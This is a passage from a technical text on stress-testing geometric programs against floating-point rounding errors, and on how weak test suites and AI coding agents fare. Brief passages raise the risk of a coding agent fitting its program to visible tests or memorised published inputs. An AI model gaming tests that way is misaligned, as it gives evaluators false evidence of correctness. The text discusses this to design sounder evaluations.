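#### From a picture to a failing program

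A wrong sign does not necessarily produce a wrong hull. To produce the missing corner of Failure A1, Kettner and colleagues reasoned that they needed a thin triangle with two almost parallel sides, and a new point near the narrow wedge formed by extending those sides. They started with p1 near (17.3, 17.3) and with p2 and p3 both near (24, 24), and scanned positions for p4 around (0.5, 0.5). This time, they coloured a position red, marking it as a candidate, if the computed signs made both sides invisible from p4.

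In the first example, some orientation tests on the starting triangle came out as zero. Using more pictures to remove this weakness led to the nine-point input with p1 near (7.3, 7.3).

The other searches also combined geometry with trial and error. The search for Failure B1, where a point sees every edge, started by placing the new point far out along the extended sides of a flat triangle. This didn't work, but placing it close to one of the sides did. The search for Failure B2 reused points from the first search in new roles and scanned for the remaining two, skipping positions where the first four points would no longer give a proper hull.

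A tester can automate most of this. A script uses exact fractions to compute the true sign at all 65,536 positions and keeps those where the obvious formula gets the sign wrong. It then adds a few more points, runs a hull program known to be fragile, and saves the input if the checker rejects the output.

An input found this way may break one version of the formula but not another, even if the versions differ only in which of the three points they start from. The search should therefore include fragile programs that use each version, as well as gift wrapping and a program with a tolerance. An exact program must pass on every saved input. If it fails, the generator or the checker is wrong.

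### Quicker ways to get close to a line

Scanning is thorough, but simpler generators produce many near-degenerate triples. One method is to choose two points, compute a third on the line through them in ordinary doubles, and let rounding push it slightly off the line. The program that traps the three-dimensional Delaunay walk in a loop places its last point this way.

Another method is to start from an exact coincidence and change one coordinate to the next double, which Python's `math.nextafter` does. The tester then knows the true answer without calculating it. If three points lie on a sloping line and one of them moves up by a single step, it is above the line. The same change moves one of the twelve points just off the circle.

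A generator should also place one point much closer to the axes than the others, as the scan did with 0.5, 12 and 24, because coordinates within a factor of two of one another can't produce a sign inversion.

A *tilted grid* combines several of these ideas. In an upright grid, the rows and columns are harmless because both products in the formula are zero when three points share a coordinate. Replacing each point (i, j) with (0.8i − 0.6j, 0.6i + 0.8j) rotates the grid by about 37 degrees. A double can't represent 0.8 or 0.6 exactly, so rounding moves many points slightly off their lines.

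In a paper on his triangulation program Triangle, Shewchuk (1996) ran Delaunay programs without exact predicates on random points, points close to a circle and tilted grids, each in three sizes. All the programs finished on the random and nearly circular points. On the tilted grids, the incremental program failed at all three sizes. A divide-and-conquer program failed at the smallest and largest sizes but finished at the middle one, so a tester who tried only that size would have missed the fault. A third program, which used a sweepline algorithm, finished every time.

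With large whole numbers, we can construct an extreme case directly. If a, b, c and d are whole numbers with ad − bc = 1, then (0, 0), (a, b) and (c, d) make a left turn with the smallest possible nonzero value. Consecutive Fibonacci numbers, in which each is the sum of the previous two, have this property up to a sign. The following points are an example:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 5527939700884757 | 8944394323791464 |
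| y | 0 | 3416454622906707 | 5527939700884757 |

The true value is exactly 1, but the obvious formula gives 0 because the two products are about 3 × 10³¹, where neighbouring doubles are more than 10¹⁵ apart. Every coordinate is a whole number that a double stores exactly, so the error doesn't come from converting the input from decimal.

### Searching for errors automatically

When nobody knows where a formula is weak, the tester can use a search program. The program runs the same calculation in doubles and with many more digits, and scores each input by how much the two results differ. It then changes the inputs, keeps the changes that raise the score, and repeats. Language models can also propose inputs for the search.

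A good score for the search is the true orientation value divided by S, which the search tries to bring close to zero. This score falls steadily as the points approach a line, and the last few digits can then be scanned as before. A score that only records whether the orientation sign is wrong would be zero for nearly every input, so it couldn't guide the search.

Symbolic tools such as Z3 can check many inputs at once. The tester turns the program's steps into conditions and adds the condition that the answer is wrong. If the tool proves that no values satisfy them all, the program never gives a wrong answer within the limits of the conditions. This can be slow, as it was for the three-way vote, because rounding makes the conditions complicated. For planar hulls, scanning and nudging are faster because we already know from the geometry where to look.

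### Relations that need no known answer

A tester can also run a program twice on related inputs and compare the outputs. A rule for how the two outputs must be related is called a *metamorphic relation*. For example, reordering the input points should not change the hull.

The six-point example with the 12% notch breaks this rule. If (6, 6) comes before the point that caused the microscopic dent, the fragile program returns the correct triangle. The program therefore gives two different hulls for the same points, so a tester can tell that one of them is wrong without knowing the true hull.

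Whether a relation must hold exactly depends on whether the machine can change the input without rounding:

| Change to the input | Must the hull stay the same? | What a violation suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the points or repeat one | Yes | Contradictory signs or badly handled ties |
| Delete a point that isn't a corner | Yes | The same |
| Multiply all coordinates by a power of two | Yes, apart from the scale, unless a coordinate overflows or loses digits to underflow | A fixed tolerance, or overflow or underflow inside the program |
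| Replace (x, y) with (−y, x), a quarter turn | Yes, apart from the turn | Contradictory signs, badly handled ties or a fused multiply-add |
| Add a whole number to whole-number coordinates, staying below 2⁵³ | Yes, apart from the shift | A formula that multiplies coordinates before subtracting |
| Multiply by 0.1, shift by an arbitrary amount or rotate by 30 degrees | No | Nothing by itself |

Multiplying the coordinates by a power of two changes only their exponents, so the obvious formula rounds in the same way at every step. Comparing the results before and after scaling therefore can't detect its rounding errors, but it is good at exposing tolerances. For example, a program with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ accepts the triangle (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) but treats its corners as collinear after they are multiplied by 2⁻²⁰.

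Shifting the points by whole numbers exposes a different fault, which is multiplying the original coordinates without first subtracting one point from the others. Shewchuk compares these two ways of calculating the same determinant. If the program subtracts first, the error depends on the distances between the points. If it doesn't, the error depends on how far the points are from the origin, so a shift to large coordinates can ruin the result.

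Without the last row of the table, a tester might report false faults. The points (0, 0), (1, 3) and (3, 9) lie on a line, so their hull has two corners. Multiplying the coordinates by 0.1 in doubles gives (0, 0), (0.1, 0.30000000000000004) and (0.30000000000000004, 0.9), which make a slight right turn. The hull of the stored points therefore has three corners, and a program that returns all three is correct.

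A program can satisfy every relation and still be wrong, for instance if it always discards the same corner, so the checker is a stronger test for hulls. Relations are more useful for problems without a short checker, such as deciding whether a point lies inside a polygon. In that case, the answer must not change when the list of corners starts at a different corner or is reversed.

### Growing polygons at random

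Random polygons are harder to generate than random points, because the edges joining random corners usually cross. *Growing and Shrinking Polygons for Random Testing of Computational Geometry Algorithms* (2016) describes a method Sergey developed for a student programming contest. Teams had to place as few cameras as possible while keeping all of a polygonal gallery in view. A server had to check every submission without crashing on unusual ones.

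Sergey's generator starts with a simple shape such as a rectangle. It attaches another shape to part of an edge and tries again if the resulting outline crosses itself. For example, attaching a 3 by 3 square to the middle of a long side of a 5 by 2 rectangle gives a polygon with eight corners. Repeating this step produces galleries with hundreds of corners.

The tests then checked general properties instead of stored answers. A triangulation of a polygon with n corners must have n − 2 triangles, and the centre of each must lie inside the polygon. Any point in the region a camera is supposed to see must be visible from it.

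Most of the faults that Sergey found in his own code came from careless treatment of floating-point results. But the tests also revealed three faults in an algorithm for computing visible regions that Joe and Simpson had published in 1985:

- It handled a camera in the middle of an edge like one at a corner, which gave errors for some polygons.
- It left out a condition, so the program could read past the end of its list of corners.
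- It went wrong when several corners lay on one line of sight and only some of them were visible.

The third fault, which Sergey calls the most subtle, appeared on large polygons with only horizontal and vertical edges. It depends on an exact alignment and would remain even with perfect arithmetic. Sergey's generators often attached shapes only at whole-number positions, which probably made such alignments common.

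Before the contest, a colleague tried to solve the galleries with CGAL's version of the same algorithm, using doubles. The program crashed on several of them, including one with 338 corners. CGAL's developers replied that the function requires exact arithmetic. The same set of polygons exposed both mistakes in a published method and rounding failures in a library used without the exact arithmetic it requires.

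Sergey fixed his own rounding problems with tolerances. The server checked 2360 submitted files without crashing, which was enough for a five-day contest. But the earlier examples show why tolerances give no guarantee for other inputs.

### Shrinking a failing input

A failure on a polygon with hundreds of corners is hard to understand, so the tester should look for a smaller input that still fails. Deleting corners one at a time may make the outline cross itself. Sergey's program instead keeps a tree of which shape it attached to which. It can then remove whole branches, or start from a shape further up the tree, and still have a proper polygon. This reduced a polygon that triggered the line-of-sight fault from 260 corners to 20.

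A failing point set is simpler to shrink. The tester deletes one point, reruns the program and the checker, and keeps the deletion if the program still fails. The remaining points must stay in the same order, because the failure may depend on it. The nine-point example shrinks to its first four points, since the program discards p4 before it reads the rest. The tester should also record the kind of failure, because shrinking may replace a missing corner with a badly handled tie and lose the original fault.

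Shortening the coordinates of a near-degenerate input usually makes the failure disappear, because it depends on their last digits. The tester should save either the binary form or 17 significant decimal digits, which are enough to recover any double. Kettner and colleagues made sure that their decimals could be converted to binary and back without changing, but they also published binary files because the C++ standard library did not guarantee an exact conversion.

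### Keeping inputs legal and fresh

A failure counts only if the input meets the specification. This is easy to check for hulls, since any non-empty list of finite doubles is legal. Polygons need more care because moving a corner by one step or rotating the outline can make two touching edges cross. The generator should check the stored coordinates in exact arithmetic after all nudging and rotation.

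The examples by Kettner and colleagues have been public since 2004, along with their programs and input files, so AI models may have seen them during training. This matters most when a model is asked to find a failing input, because it could repeat a published one. It also matters if a coding agent can see the tests and adjust its program to pass them. The tester can make new versions of the published inputs by multiplying the coordinates by a power of two or rotating the points by 90 degrees. Without fused multiply-add instructions, the obvious formula makes exactly the same sign errors on the new versions, though their digits look different.

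Ideally, the tester should generate new inputs with a secret random seed after the program is submitted. The tester can use one set of inputs while developing the generators and keep another for the final evaluation. Once the results on particular inputs reach a model or its developers, those inputs should move to the development set.

A test with fresh coordinates can still pose a familiar task. Convex hulls are a standard example of fragile geometry, so a model may have learned to use exact predicates for them but not for other problems that need them. To check this, a tester would have to include less familiar problems that depend on computing the same kind of sign.

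## What ordinary tests miss

Several studies have measured how often programs pass their tests but are still wrong. They show how weak ordinary tests tend to be, but not how often geometric programs fail, because most of the studies cover code with little or no floating-point arithmetic.

### More tests, lower scores

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks that researchers long used to compare AI models. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that automatically generates extra tests by prompting a language model for inputs and by altering existing ones. It raised the average number of tests per task from 9.6 to 764.1, according to the *EvalPlus Poster*. The 2023 paper reports that the largest drop in success rate across the 26 models tested was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. EvalPlus also corrected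 errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions.

These figures are out of date. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) found in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* that Claude Sonnet 4 failed only 2 of the 164 tasks. But the problem has reappeared on harder tasks. SWE-bench Verified gives an AI agent 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and checks each repair with the tests that the projects' developers wrote when they fixed the problem themselves. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened these tests in *SWE-ABS*. They first added tests for lines that a repair affects but the old tests never ran. Then they had a language model write plausible but wrong repairs, and added tests to reject the ones that still passed.

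The 30 leading agents had produced 11,041 repairs that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or about 20%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. One task involved passing a database password to a function that accepts only text. The original test tried one password, which was already text, so 25 repairs passed without converting the password to text.

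A stronger test can also reject correct code, for example by requiring the exact wording of an error message. Yu and colleagues looked for such tests and loosened them, but they used a majority vote of three language models to decide which altered repairs were equivalent to the correct one, so the 20% depends partly on AI judgement. They also found that the tests for a harder set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, needed strengthening about as often, so difficult tasks don't necessarily have good tests.

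### Faulty programs that a contest site accepted

The most carefully checked count comes from programming contests. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, runs each submitted program on hidden official tests and accepts it if it passes them all. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) audited 20,375 accepted C++ programs, up to 200 for each of 106 problems. They gave five coding agents the text of each problem and one correct solution, and asked for up to 50 inputs likely to expose a faulty program. The agents did not see the official tests or the programs being audited.

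One of the programs AtCoder had accepted was meant to find the length of the longest piece of text that occurs twice in a string. For the string "aa" it returned 0 instead of 1, because it skipped an update in the first row of its table.

A disagreement between a program and an expected answer doesn't prove that the program is wrong, since the expected answer may be wrong or the input may break the rules of the problem. Xie and colleagues therefore checked every disagreement in several ways:

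1. The expected answer had to be the one on which eight human-written, accepted solutions agreed.
2. If that answer was in dispute, a slow program that tries all possibilities decided.
3. A separate program, written from the problem text alone, had to confirm that the input was legal.
4. The failure had to recur when they ran the program again on one fixed machine.

For the agent that they examined most closely, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, the count shrank as follows:

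| Step | Programs left |
|---|---|
| Codex's tests find an error that the official tests do not | 746 |
| Remove 10 that the official tests stop for running too long | 736 |
| Remove 7 whose failure did not recur reliably | 729 |
| Remove 125 for which the expected answer was the outlier | 604 |
| Remove 15 floating-point artefacts | 589 |

Xie and colleagues checked each flag against the answers of 80 other accepted programs. In the 125 withdrawn cases, the majority agreed with the flagged program and disagreed with the eight references. All but two of these cases came from a single problem, so one bad set of references would have added more than a hundred incorrect flags to the audit. The answers from the last 15 programs differed from the expected ones only within the permitted rounding error.

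As a final check, Xie and colleagues ran new solutions on the failing inputs. These solutions were written without access to the expected answers or, when the failure was a wrong answer, to the faulty code. The check overturned none of the 589. On one problem, the new solution misread the task in the same way as the faulty programs, so an exhaustive calculation was needed to determine the correct answer.

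Together the five agents exposed 906 faulty programs, about 4.4% of the sample, including 317 that Codex had not caught. Checking that inputs were legal eliminated another 1,094 candidates that had failed only on illegal inputs. The 4.4% figure is a minimum for these submissions, not an estimate for the whole site.

Xie and colleagues also ran the agents' tests on 26,682 faulty programs that AtCoder had rejected. The official tests still caught the most, 93.6%, not counting programs that only ran too long. The agents' tests caught between 91.9% and 93.2%, and the same number of random inputs caught 82.7%. Codex's tests missed 1,136 programs that the official tests rejected, so it makes sense to add an agent's tests to a good existing suite but not to replace the suite with them.

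People wrote all of these programs. Xie and colleagues collected 1,964 AI-written attempts at 41 recent problems from another contest site, Codeforces. Of these, 596 compiled and passed the sample tests printed with the problems, but at least 63 of those (11%) were wrong. Passing was weak evidence of correctness because each problem typically had only one sample input. Fifty inputs from an agent caught 95% of the 63 wrong programs, while a similar number of random inputs caught 45%.

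More random inputs would probably not have closed that gap. On a third set of problems, the first random input caught 65% of the faulty programs that twenty caught. After the fifth, each further random input exposed 0.4% more of the known faulty programs, compared with 2.6% for each further input from an agent.

### When agents choose their own tests

The agents in that study were asked only to write tests that break programs. When a user asks for a program, the agent chooses what tests to write along the way. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu (2026) argues for *fuzzing*, running a program on many randomly generated inputs. He previously worked at Centaur, a processor company that wrote almost no tests by hand and kept about a thousand machines generating and running them. When he asks an AI agent to write a fuzzer, the fuzzer finds real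 and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes. But he finds that these fuzzers vary the inputs poorly and miss things that even a hasty human tester would try.

In September 2026 he published an experiment on whether instructions help. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a decompressor for Zstd, a common file compression format, from its published specification. He compared 26 versions of the prompt, which ranged from no advice on testing to requests for particular methods or tools, and four *skills*, which are files of instructions an agent can consult. Each version had 160 runs, split between two levels of effort, and hidden tests were used to score the results.

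No version did dramatically better than the others, and giving no advice worked better than most of the advice. The agents usually wrote the tests they would have written anyway and used the requested method only superficially:

- Agents told to use fuzzing mostly fed in random bytes, which the decompressor rejects immediately as invalid. Only 10 of 160 runs generated random inputs with the right structure, and half of those found real bugs.
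- Agents told to use QuickCheck, a library that tests general properties on random inputs, checked only one property in 63 of 160 runs.
- Agents told to compare two implementations tended to write the same thing twice, with the same bug in both.
- Agents given formal tools mostly proved simple facts about arithmetic that had little to do with the likely bugs.

One of the skills, which he had written in a minute or two, told agents to think about likely mistakes first and to choose inputs that would reveal them. It scored highest, but its advice still often failed. Zstd requires a program to read certain sequences of bits in reverse order. In one run the agent identified this as a risk, worked out the answer separately and reviewed its code, but still got the order wrong. Its test for this mistake missed it because the input was a palindrome, which is the same in both directions.

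Zstd works entirely with bits and whole numbers, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about rounding. It does show that an agent can know where a bug is likely and still choose an input that can't reveal it. A geometric test suite whose points all have small whole-number coordinates has the same defect as the palindrome, because the correct program and the fragile one give the same answers on it.

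Rounding errors are unusually hard to find by chance, as a comparison with another mistake from the experiment shows. At one point a Zstd decompressor must compute a + 256b + 32,512 from two bytes a and b. Many agents replaced the last addition with a bitwise OR, which combines two numbers bit by bit without carrying. The two operations give the same result when b = 0, so a test that uses only that value passes. But the results differ for 254 of the 256 possible values of b, so a random test that reaches this line would almost certainly expose the error. For three random points in a square, the chance that rounding puts the orientation sign in doubt was only about one in 250 trillion.

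### How far this applies to numerical code

Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the 589 faulty programs by type of mistake. Only 23 fell under "precision", compared with 97 under "special-case missing" and 62 under "integer overflow". These labels are rough, since a second model agreed with only 43% of them in a sample of 60. Xie and colleagues also left out problems that have more than one valid answer or need a special program to judge the output, which probably removed many geometric tasks.

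*InfraDev* (2026) tested coding agents on the software that people use to train and run AI models. It too found that a project's own tests don't reliably show whether code is correct. When the agents' code computed wrong values, the cause was the algorithm, not a lack of precision. This is some evidence that rounding causes a small share of the numerical mistakes in AI-written code, and that a test built around rounding covers a narrow class of faults. But a study can count only the faults that its own tests reveal. If hardly any of those tests contain near-degenerate inputs, rounding faults will look rare even if they are common.

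It's also unclear whether an agent asked to audit numerical code would find the inputs that expose large errors. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026), language models were better than random generation at finding such inputs. But a dedicated tool, FPGen, typically found floating-point errors 4 to 10 orders of magnitude larger. Still, the models occasionally found extreme cases that the older tools had missed.

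The closest measurement on geometric code comes from van der Hoog, Reinstädtler and Rotenberg (2025), in *Practical Insertion-Only Convex Hull*. They wrote a program that updates a convex hull as new points arrive, and ran it with three versions of its predicates. The "naïve" version evaluates the equation of a line directly in floating-point arithmetic. The "quadratic" version rewrites each predicate as a formula with products, and the third uses exact predicates from CGAL. Each run had about a million insertions and a million queries, and stopped as soon as an answer differed from the exact one. They did ten runs for each kind of random input:

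| Random points | Naïve: runs with an error | Quadratic: runs with an error |
|---|---|---|
| In a box | 0% | 0% |
| In a bell-shaped cloud | 0% | 0% |
| In a disk | 0% | 0% |
| On a circle | 100% | 0% |

The naïve version made no errors on points drawn from a box, a bell curve or a disk, but it failed every time on a million points on a circle, where neighbouring points are so close together that they almost lie on a line. A tester who had tried only the first three kinds of input would have approved it.

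Van der Hoog and colleagues conclude from the last column that rounding is of no practical concern for convex hulls, and that exact predicates aren't worth the extra computation. This is reasonable for data like theirs, and it is the best available argument that fragile predicates seldom matter. However, they tested random points, which almost never come close enough to a line to make such a formula give a wrong result. They also describe the quadratic version as robust unless a number overflows, but the examples by Kettner and colleagues show that this isn't true of the orientation formula for arbitrary doubles.

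### Comparing the two kinds of test on the same programs

None of these studies ran AI-written geometric programs on both ordinary tests and hard inputs, and no other published study appears to have done so. The comparison would be fairly cheap:

1. Write the specification and the checker, and prepare both sets of inputs before collecting any programs.
2. Ask an AI system for the same program many times in separate sessions, using the same prompt each time.
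3. Run every program on the ordinary tests and on the hard inputs, with the same checker and time limit for both.
4. Count the programs in each of four groups.

With invented numbers for 100 programs, the result could look like this:

| | Passes every hard input | Fails on a hard input |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every ordinary test | 54 | 36 |
| Fails an ordinary test | 1 | 9 |

The main result is that 36 of the 100 programs (36%) passed the ordinary tests but failed on a hard input. The 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 46%, and it applies only to this system, prompt and task.

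Someone deciding whether to accept a program that has passed the ordinary tests would also want to know what share of the passing programs are wrong. Here, 36 of 90 are wrong, or 40%. A system can have a lower main figure than another but a higher share of wrong programs among those that pass. If another system wrote 100 programs, and 20 passed the ordinary tests but 16 of those failed on hard inputs, its main figure would be 16%, but 80% of the programs that a user might accept would be wrong.

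The single program in the lower left group is also worth checking. It might be exact but too slow for a large ordinary input, or the ordinary test might be faulty.

How much ordinary tests miss depends largely on which tests are chosen, because a tester can inflate the figure by writing weak ones. One safeguard is to use several sets of tests and report the results for each separately. These could include tests the AI system wrote for its own program, tests written by a programmer who doesn't know the purpose of the study, and tests on random points.

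The two sets should also contain the same number of inputs, as the agents' and random sets did in the AtCoder audit. A program that fails on one input in a hundred is much more likely to fail at least once in a thousand tries than in ten. If the hard set were larger, any extra faults it exposed might be due to its size rather than its difficulty.

The tester can check the setup by running it on an exact hull program, which should pass every test, and on the incremental program by Kettner and colleagues, which should pass the ordinary tests but fail on hard inputs.

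The choice of test inputs partly determines the result. The tester chooses hard inputs because they break the obvious formula, so the main figure mostly reflects how many programs use that formula without protection. It measures how often passing ordinary tests leads someone to accept a program that does not meet its specification, not the chance that a user will get a wrong hull.

### What 10,000 passed tests prove

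If a program fails on a fraction p of all inputs from some random generator, the chance that it passes n independent tests from that generator is (1 − p)^n. For n = 10,000 and p = 0.03%, this is about 5%, and it is lower for any higher p. A tester whose program passes all 10,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.03%. For other large n, the bound is roughly 3/n.

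The calculation is correct, but p is the failure rate on inputs from that generator. The chance that any triple in 10,000 random sets of 100 points has a doubtful sign was at most about six in a million. A program with the obvious orientation formula and sound rules for ties will therefore almost certainly pass all 10,000 tests, and its failure rate on such inputs is far below 0.03%. The same program can still fail on every input in a collection of hard ones, and these tests would miss those failures because the generator almost never produces such inputs.

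The experiment by van der Hoog and colleagues shows the same thing with real data. The naïve version made no errors in 30 runs on boxes, bells and disks, a total of about 63 million insertions and queries. If we treat these as independent tests, the upper bound on the error rate is about one in 20 million operations. On the circle, the same version made at least one error in every run of about two million operations.

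To estimate the failure rate in actual use, the tester would have to know how often hard inputs occur there. If one survey file in a hundred contained an arrangement of points that breaks the program, the program would fail on 1% of files, more than thirty times the 0.03% bound. Nobody seems to have measured how often hard inputs occur in the use of hull programs. Passing 10,000 hard inputs wouldn't show this either, because it would give the same bound only for inputs from the hard generator.

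The bound also assumes that the tests were not used in writing the program. If an agent keeps changing its code until a fixed list of 10,000 tests passes, the clean run is guaranteed and is no longer evidence about the failure rate.

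## How AI systems do on fragile numerical code

The published test closest to the comparison described above is small. In December 2025, a programmer posted *Square Minus Square*, in which coding agents had to write a Rust program that subtracts one rotated square from another and divides what remains into triangles. No agent fully succeeded.

### Results on geometric tasks

Subtracting squares is harder than it sounds, because the shape of the answer depends on how the squares lie:

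| Position of the second square | What remains of the first | Triangles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on top of the first | Nothing | 0 |
| Same size and centre, turned by 45 degrees | Four separate corners | 4 |
| Smaller and completely inside | A ring | 8 |
| Mostly inside, with one corner sticking out through a side | One piece without a hole | 7 |

The corner just touches the side at a position between the last two rows. Rotating the square has already rounded the coordinates of its corners, so a program that uses doubles may put this corner on either side of the line. The test mixes case analysis with rounding, so a failure doesn't show which one caused it.

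Each agent had only two runs, and only the better one counted. An agent that succeeds 78% of the time would still fail both runs about 5% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about any single agent. The failure of all the agents is stronger evidence that the task was hard at the time. No results for newer models appear to have been published. However, *Formally verified polygon intersection* reports that in June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a polygon intersection program with a machine-checked proof at the first attempt, where earlier models had failed. That program uses exact fractions, but its success is still a good reason not to call the square task unsolved.

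Vira and Harris (2026), in *Spatial Competence Benchmark*, gave three models 25 sets of points and asked for the Delaunay triangulation of each. The models had to return the triangles themselves, not a program. In one setting they had only the prompt, and in the other they could also run Python and search the web. With one attempt per set, they got this many right:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
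|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 4% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 64% |

Vira and Harris attribute the improvement to library calls, which replace the circle tests that the model gets wrong without tools. In a typical failure, many triangles looked plausible locally but did not form a correct triangulation. In one case, a model returned an empty list with a statement that the task was infeasible. But with tools, GPT-5.2's average score for combining solid shapes fell from 83.1% to 71.6%.

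The points were in general position, so a program with fragile predicates would probably have passed. The experiment still shows how much a result can depend on whether the model is allowed to run code, so a score from one setting shouldn't be reported as the model's ability in the other.

*Benchmarking PhD-Level Coding in 3D Geometric Computer Vision* (2026) used unit tests to check functions that eight models wrote for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes from images. All eight failed on one function that the paper describes as very simple. The models' mistakes included misused formulas, invalid inputs and invented code, which exact arithmetic would not fix.

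### Geometry in programming contests

*AetherCode* (2025) collected 456 problems from leading programming contests, 36 of them in computational geometry. Most of the 13 models tested struggled with the geometry problems. OpenAI's o4-mini-high was the exception, and it also had the best overall score, 35.5%. The project recruited 67 experienced contestants, who added test inputs until the tests accepted every correct program in a large collection of human solutions and rejected every incorrect one.

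*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that all the models it tested struggled with case work but did well on types of problem where a memorised outline of the code helps. We would expect the same pattern in geometry, where the outline of a hull algorithm is in textbooks and the rules for ties are case work.

Both results are out of date. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, and another OpenAI entry won at AtCoder in 2026. Such systems are probably no longer weak at contest geometry, although neither contest result includes a separate geometry score.

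However, success in contests may not carry over to code that must handle arbitrary doubles. Many contest problems give whole-number coordinates with a stated maximum, so contestants can work out how many bits they need and use exact integers. If the answer is a decimal number, the judges usually accept a small error. Contestants also learn when a submission is wrong and can try again. At the 2025 finals, an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the hardest problem. Someone who receives a hull program from an AI system gets no such feedback unless they build their own checker.

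### Recognising rounding errors in code

There is more evidence on ordinary numerical code. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can spot floating-point errors by reading code. Its benchmark, InterFLOPBench, has 90 short C functions and 1,130 samples, each pairing a function with specific input values. The model has to say either that there is no error or which of six errors will occur: cancellation (subtracting two nearly equal numbers), an equality comparison between floating-point numbers, division by zero, overflow, underflow, or a result that is "not a number".

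The score is the F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the errors that the model correctly reports, FP its false alarms and FN the errors it misses. For example, cancellation occurs 208 times. If a model reports it 200 times and is right 150 times, it has 50 false alarms and 58 misses, so its F1 score is 300/408, or 0.74. Reporting cancellation for all 1,130 samples would miss nothing but would score only 0.31.

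The average score across 17 models was 0.83 for division by zero, 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation. These averages include models as old as Mistral 7B, from October 2023. Two recent models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 27B, exceeded 0.90, so the low average for cancellation is not a reliable description of current models.

The reference labels came from FPChecker, a tool that monitors a program's arithmetic as it runs. The answers from gpt-oss-120b differed from these labels in 86 samples. Taldir and colleagues checked those samples by hand and with a second tool, and found that the model was right in 28. FPChecker had missed tests for inequality, invalid arguments to library functions such as the logarithm, and cancellations inside fused multiply-add instructions. The team then changed the C code so that FPChecker would detect these errors, and scored all the models against the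 improved labels.

Two kinds of disagreement remain. The benchmark counts an error whenever a subtraction cancels, even if the result is unharmed. It also misses results that silently lose 26 or more binary digits without triggering one of the six labels, and a model that warns about such a loss is marked down. Taldir and colleagues deliberately left these cases alone to keep the question of whether an event occurs separate from how accurate the output is.

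That choice also makes a high score weak evidence about geometric programs. The orientation test for (0, 0), (1000, 1001) and (1001, 1002) subtracts 1,002,001 from 1,002,000. This is cancellation by the definition above, but every step is exact and the answer, a right turn, is correct. With the coordinates of the missing hull corner described earlier, the same subtraction gives the wrong sign. No label covers whether the program then takes the wrong branch, which is what matters. Even the comparison label doesn't, because a hull program checks whether a value is less than zero, not whether two values are equal.

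The models tended to check the inputs and the final result but not the intermediate steps, so they missed overflows there. This weakness matters for geometric predicates, because an orientation test on 32-bit coordinates can overflow at an intermediate step in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Finding bad inputs and repairing formulas

Nguyen, Gulzar and Sundararajah (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expression in Scientific Software*, asked models to detect and address rounding errors. The first version dates from April 2026, and a later version added Claude Opus 4.8.

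In one task, the models looked for inputs that produce large errors in 21 functions from numerical libraries. In each round, a script fixed some of the inputs at the best values found so far, reported the size of the error to the model, and prompted it to choose the rest. The competing tool, FPGen, analyses the paths through a program symbolically. The errors it found were typically much larger, as mentioned in the previous section, but it found the largest error for only nine functions. A model found the largest for another nine, and the results were comparable for the other three.

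Most of these errors would be harmless in a program that branches on a sign, because a sign can flip only if the relative error is at least 1. The four models in the later version together found relative errors of about 1 or more in eight functions, and FPGen did in seven. Only five functions were on both lists, which suggests using both methods. The small model Phi4 reached this level on all eight functions and Claude Opus 4.8 on three, so the strongest general model is not necessarily the best at finding hard inputs.

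#### Accurate answers to a different question

In the other task, the models had to rewrite formulas so that rounding does less damage. An example that the April version presents as a success shows how such a test can go wrong. The original formula was

x(x − 1)e^(2y) / r²,

where r is the remainder when e^y is divided by √(cos y). The model Qwen3 replaced r² with cos y, and the new formula scored 100% for accuracy. But the two formulas are not equal. For y = 1, r² is about 0.263 and cos y is about 0.540, so the new formula gives roughly half the correct value. It can be evaluated with very little rounding error, and that seems to be all the score measured.

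The later version checks whether a rewrite still means the same thing. It rejects a formula that has lost a variable or all its conditions, tries to prove equality by algebra, and otherwise compares the two formulas at special values, at random points and right next to each threshold where the formula changes branch. The results against Herbie, an established tool for rewriting formulas, then looked much less favourable to the models:

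| | April version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas | 2,470 | 2,037 |
| A model achieved higher accuracy than Herbie | 65.4% | 24% |
| A model improved a formula that Herbie could not | 422 of 431 | 79 of 129 |

The formulas and models also changed between the versions, so the check may not explain the whole difference. In the later version, Herbie improved 93.7% of the formulas, the models together improved 67.2%, and Claude Opus 4.8 alone improved about 45%. The models did best where one well-known identity removes the problem, such as replacing a quotient of exponentials with a hyperbolic tangent. Herbie works in small steps and has no rule for some of these identities.

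Only about 54% of Opus 4.8's rewrites passed the check for equivalence. Around 16% had lost all their conditions, which would break a geometric program, where nearly everything depends on the branches. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on formulas with long constants, improving about a fifth of them, compared with 88% for Herbie. Nguyen and colleagues explain that models process such a constant as a string of fragments, and that one wrong digit changes the formula.

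### Why a program failed

None of these results tells us what an AI system would need in order to write a correct hull program. When such a program fails on a hard input, there are at least four possible causes, and they call for different remedies:

| Cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model does not know the hazard | Shown the obvious formula and asked what could go wrong, it does not mention nearly collinear points |
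| It knows the hazard but does not act unasked | It describes the problem when asked, fails when simply told to write a hull function, and passes when the prompt requires exact results |
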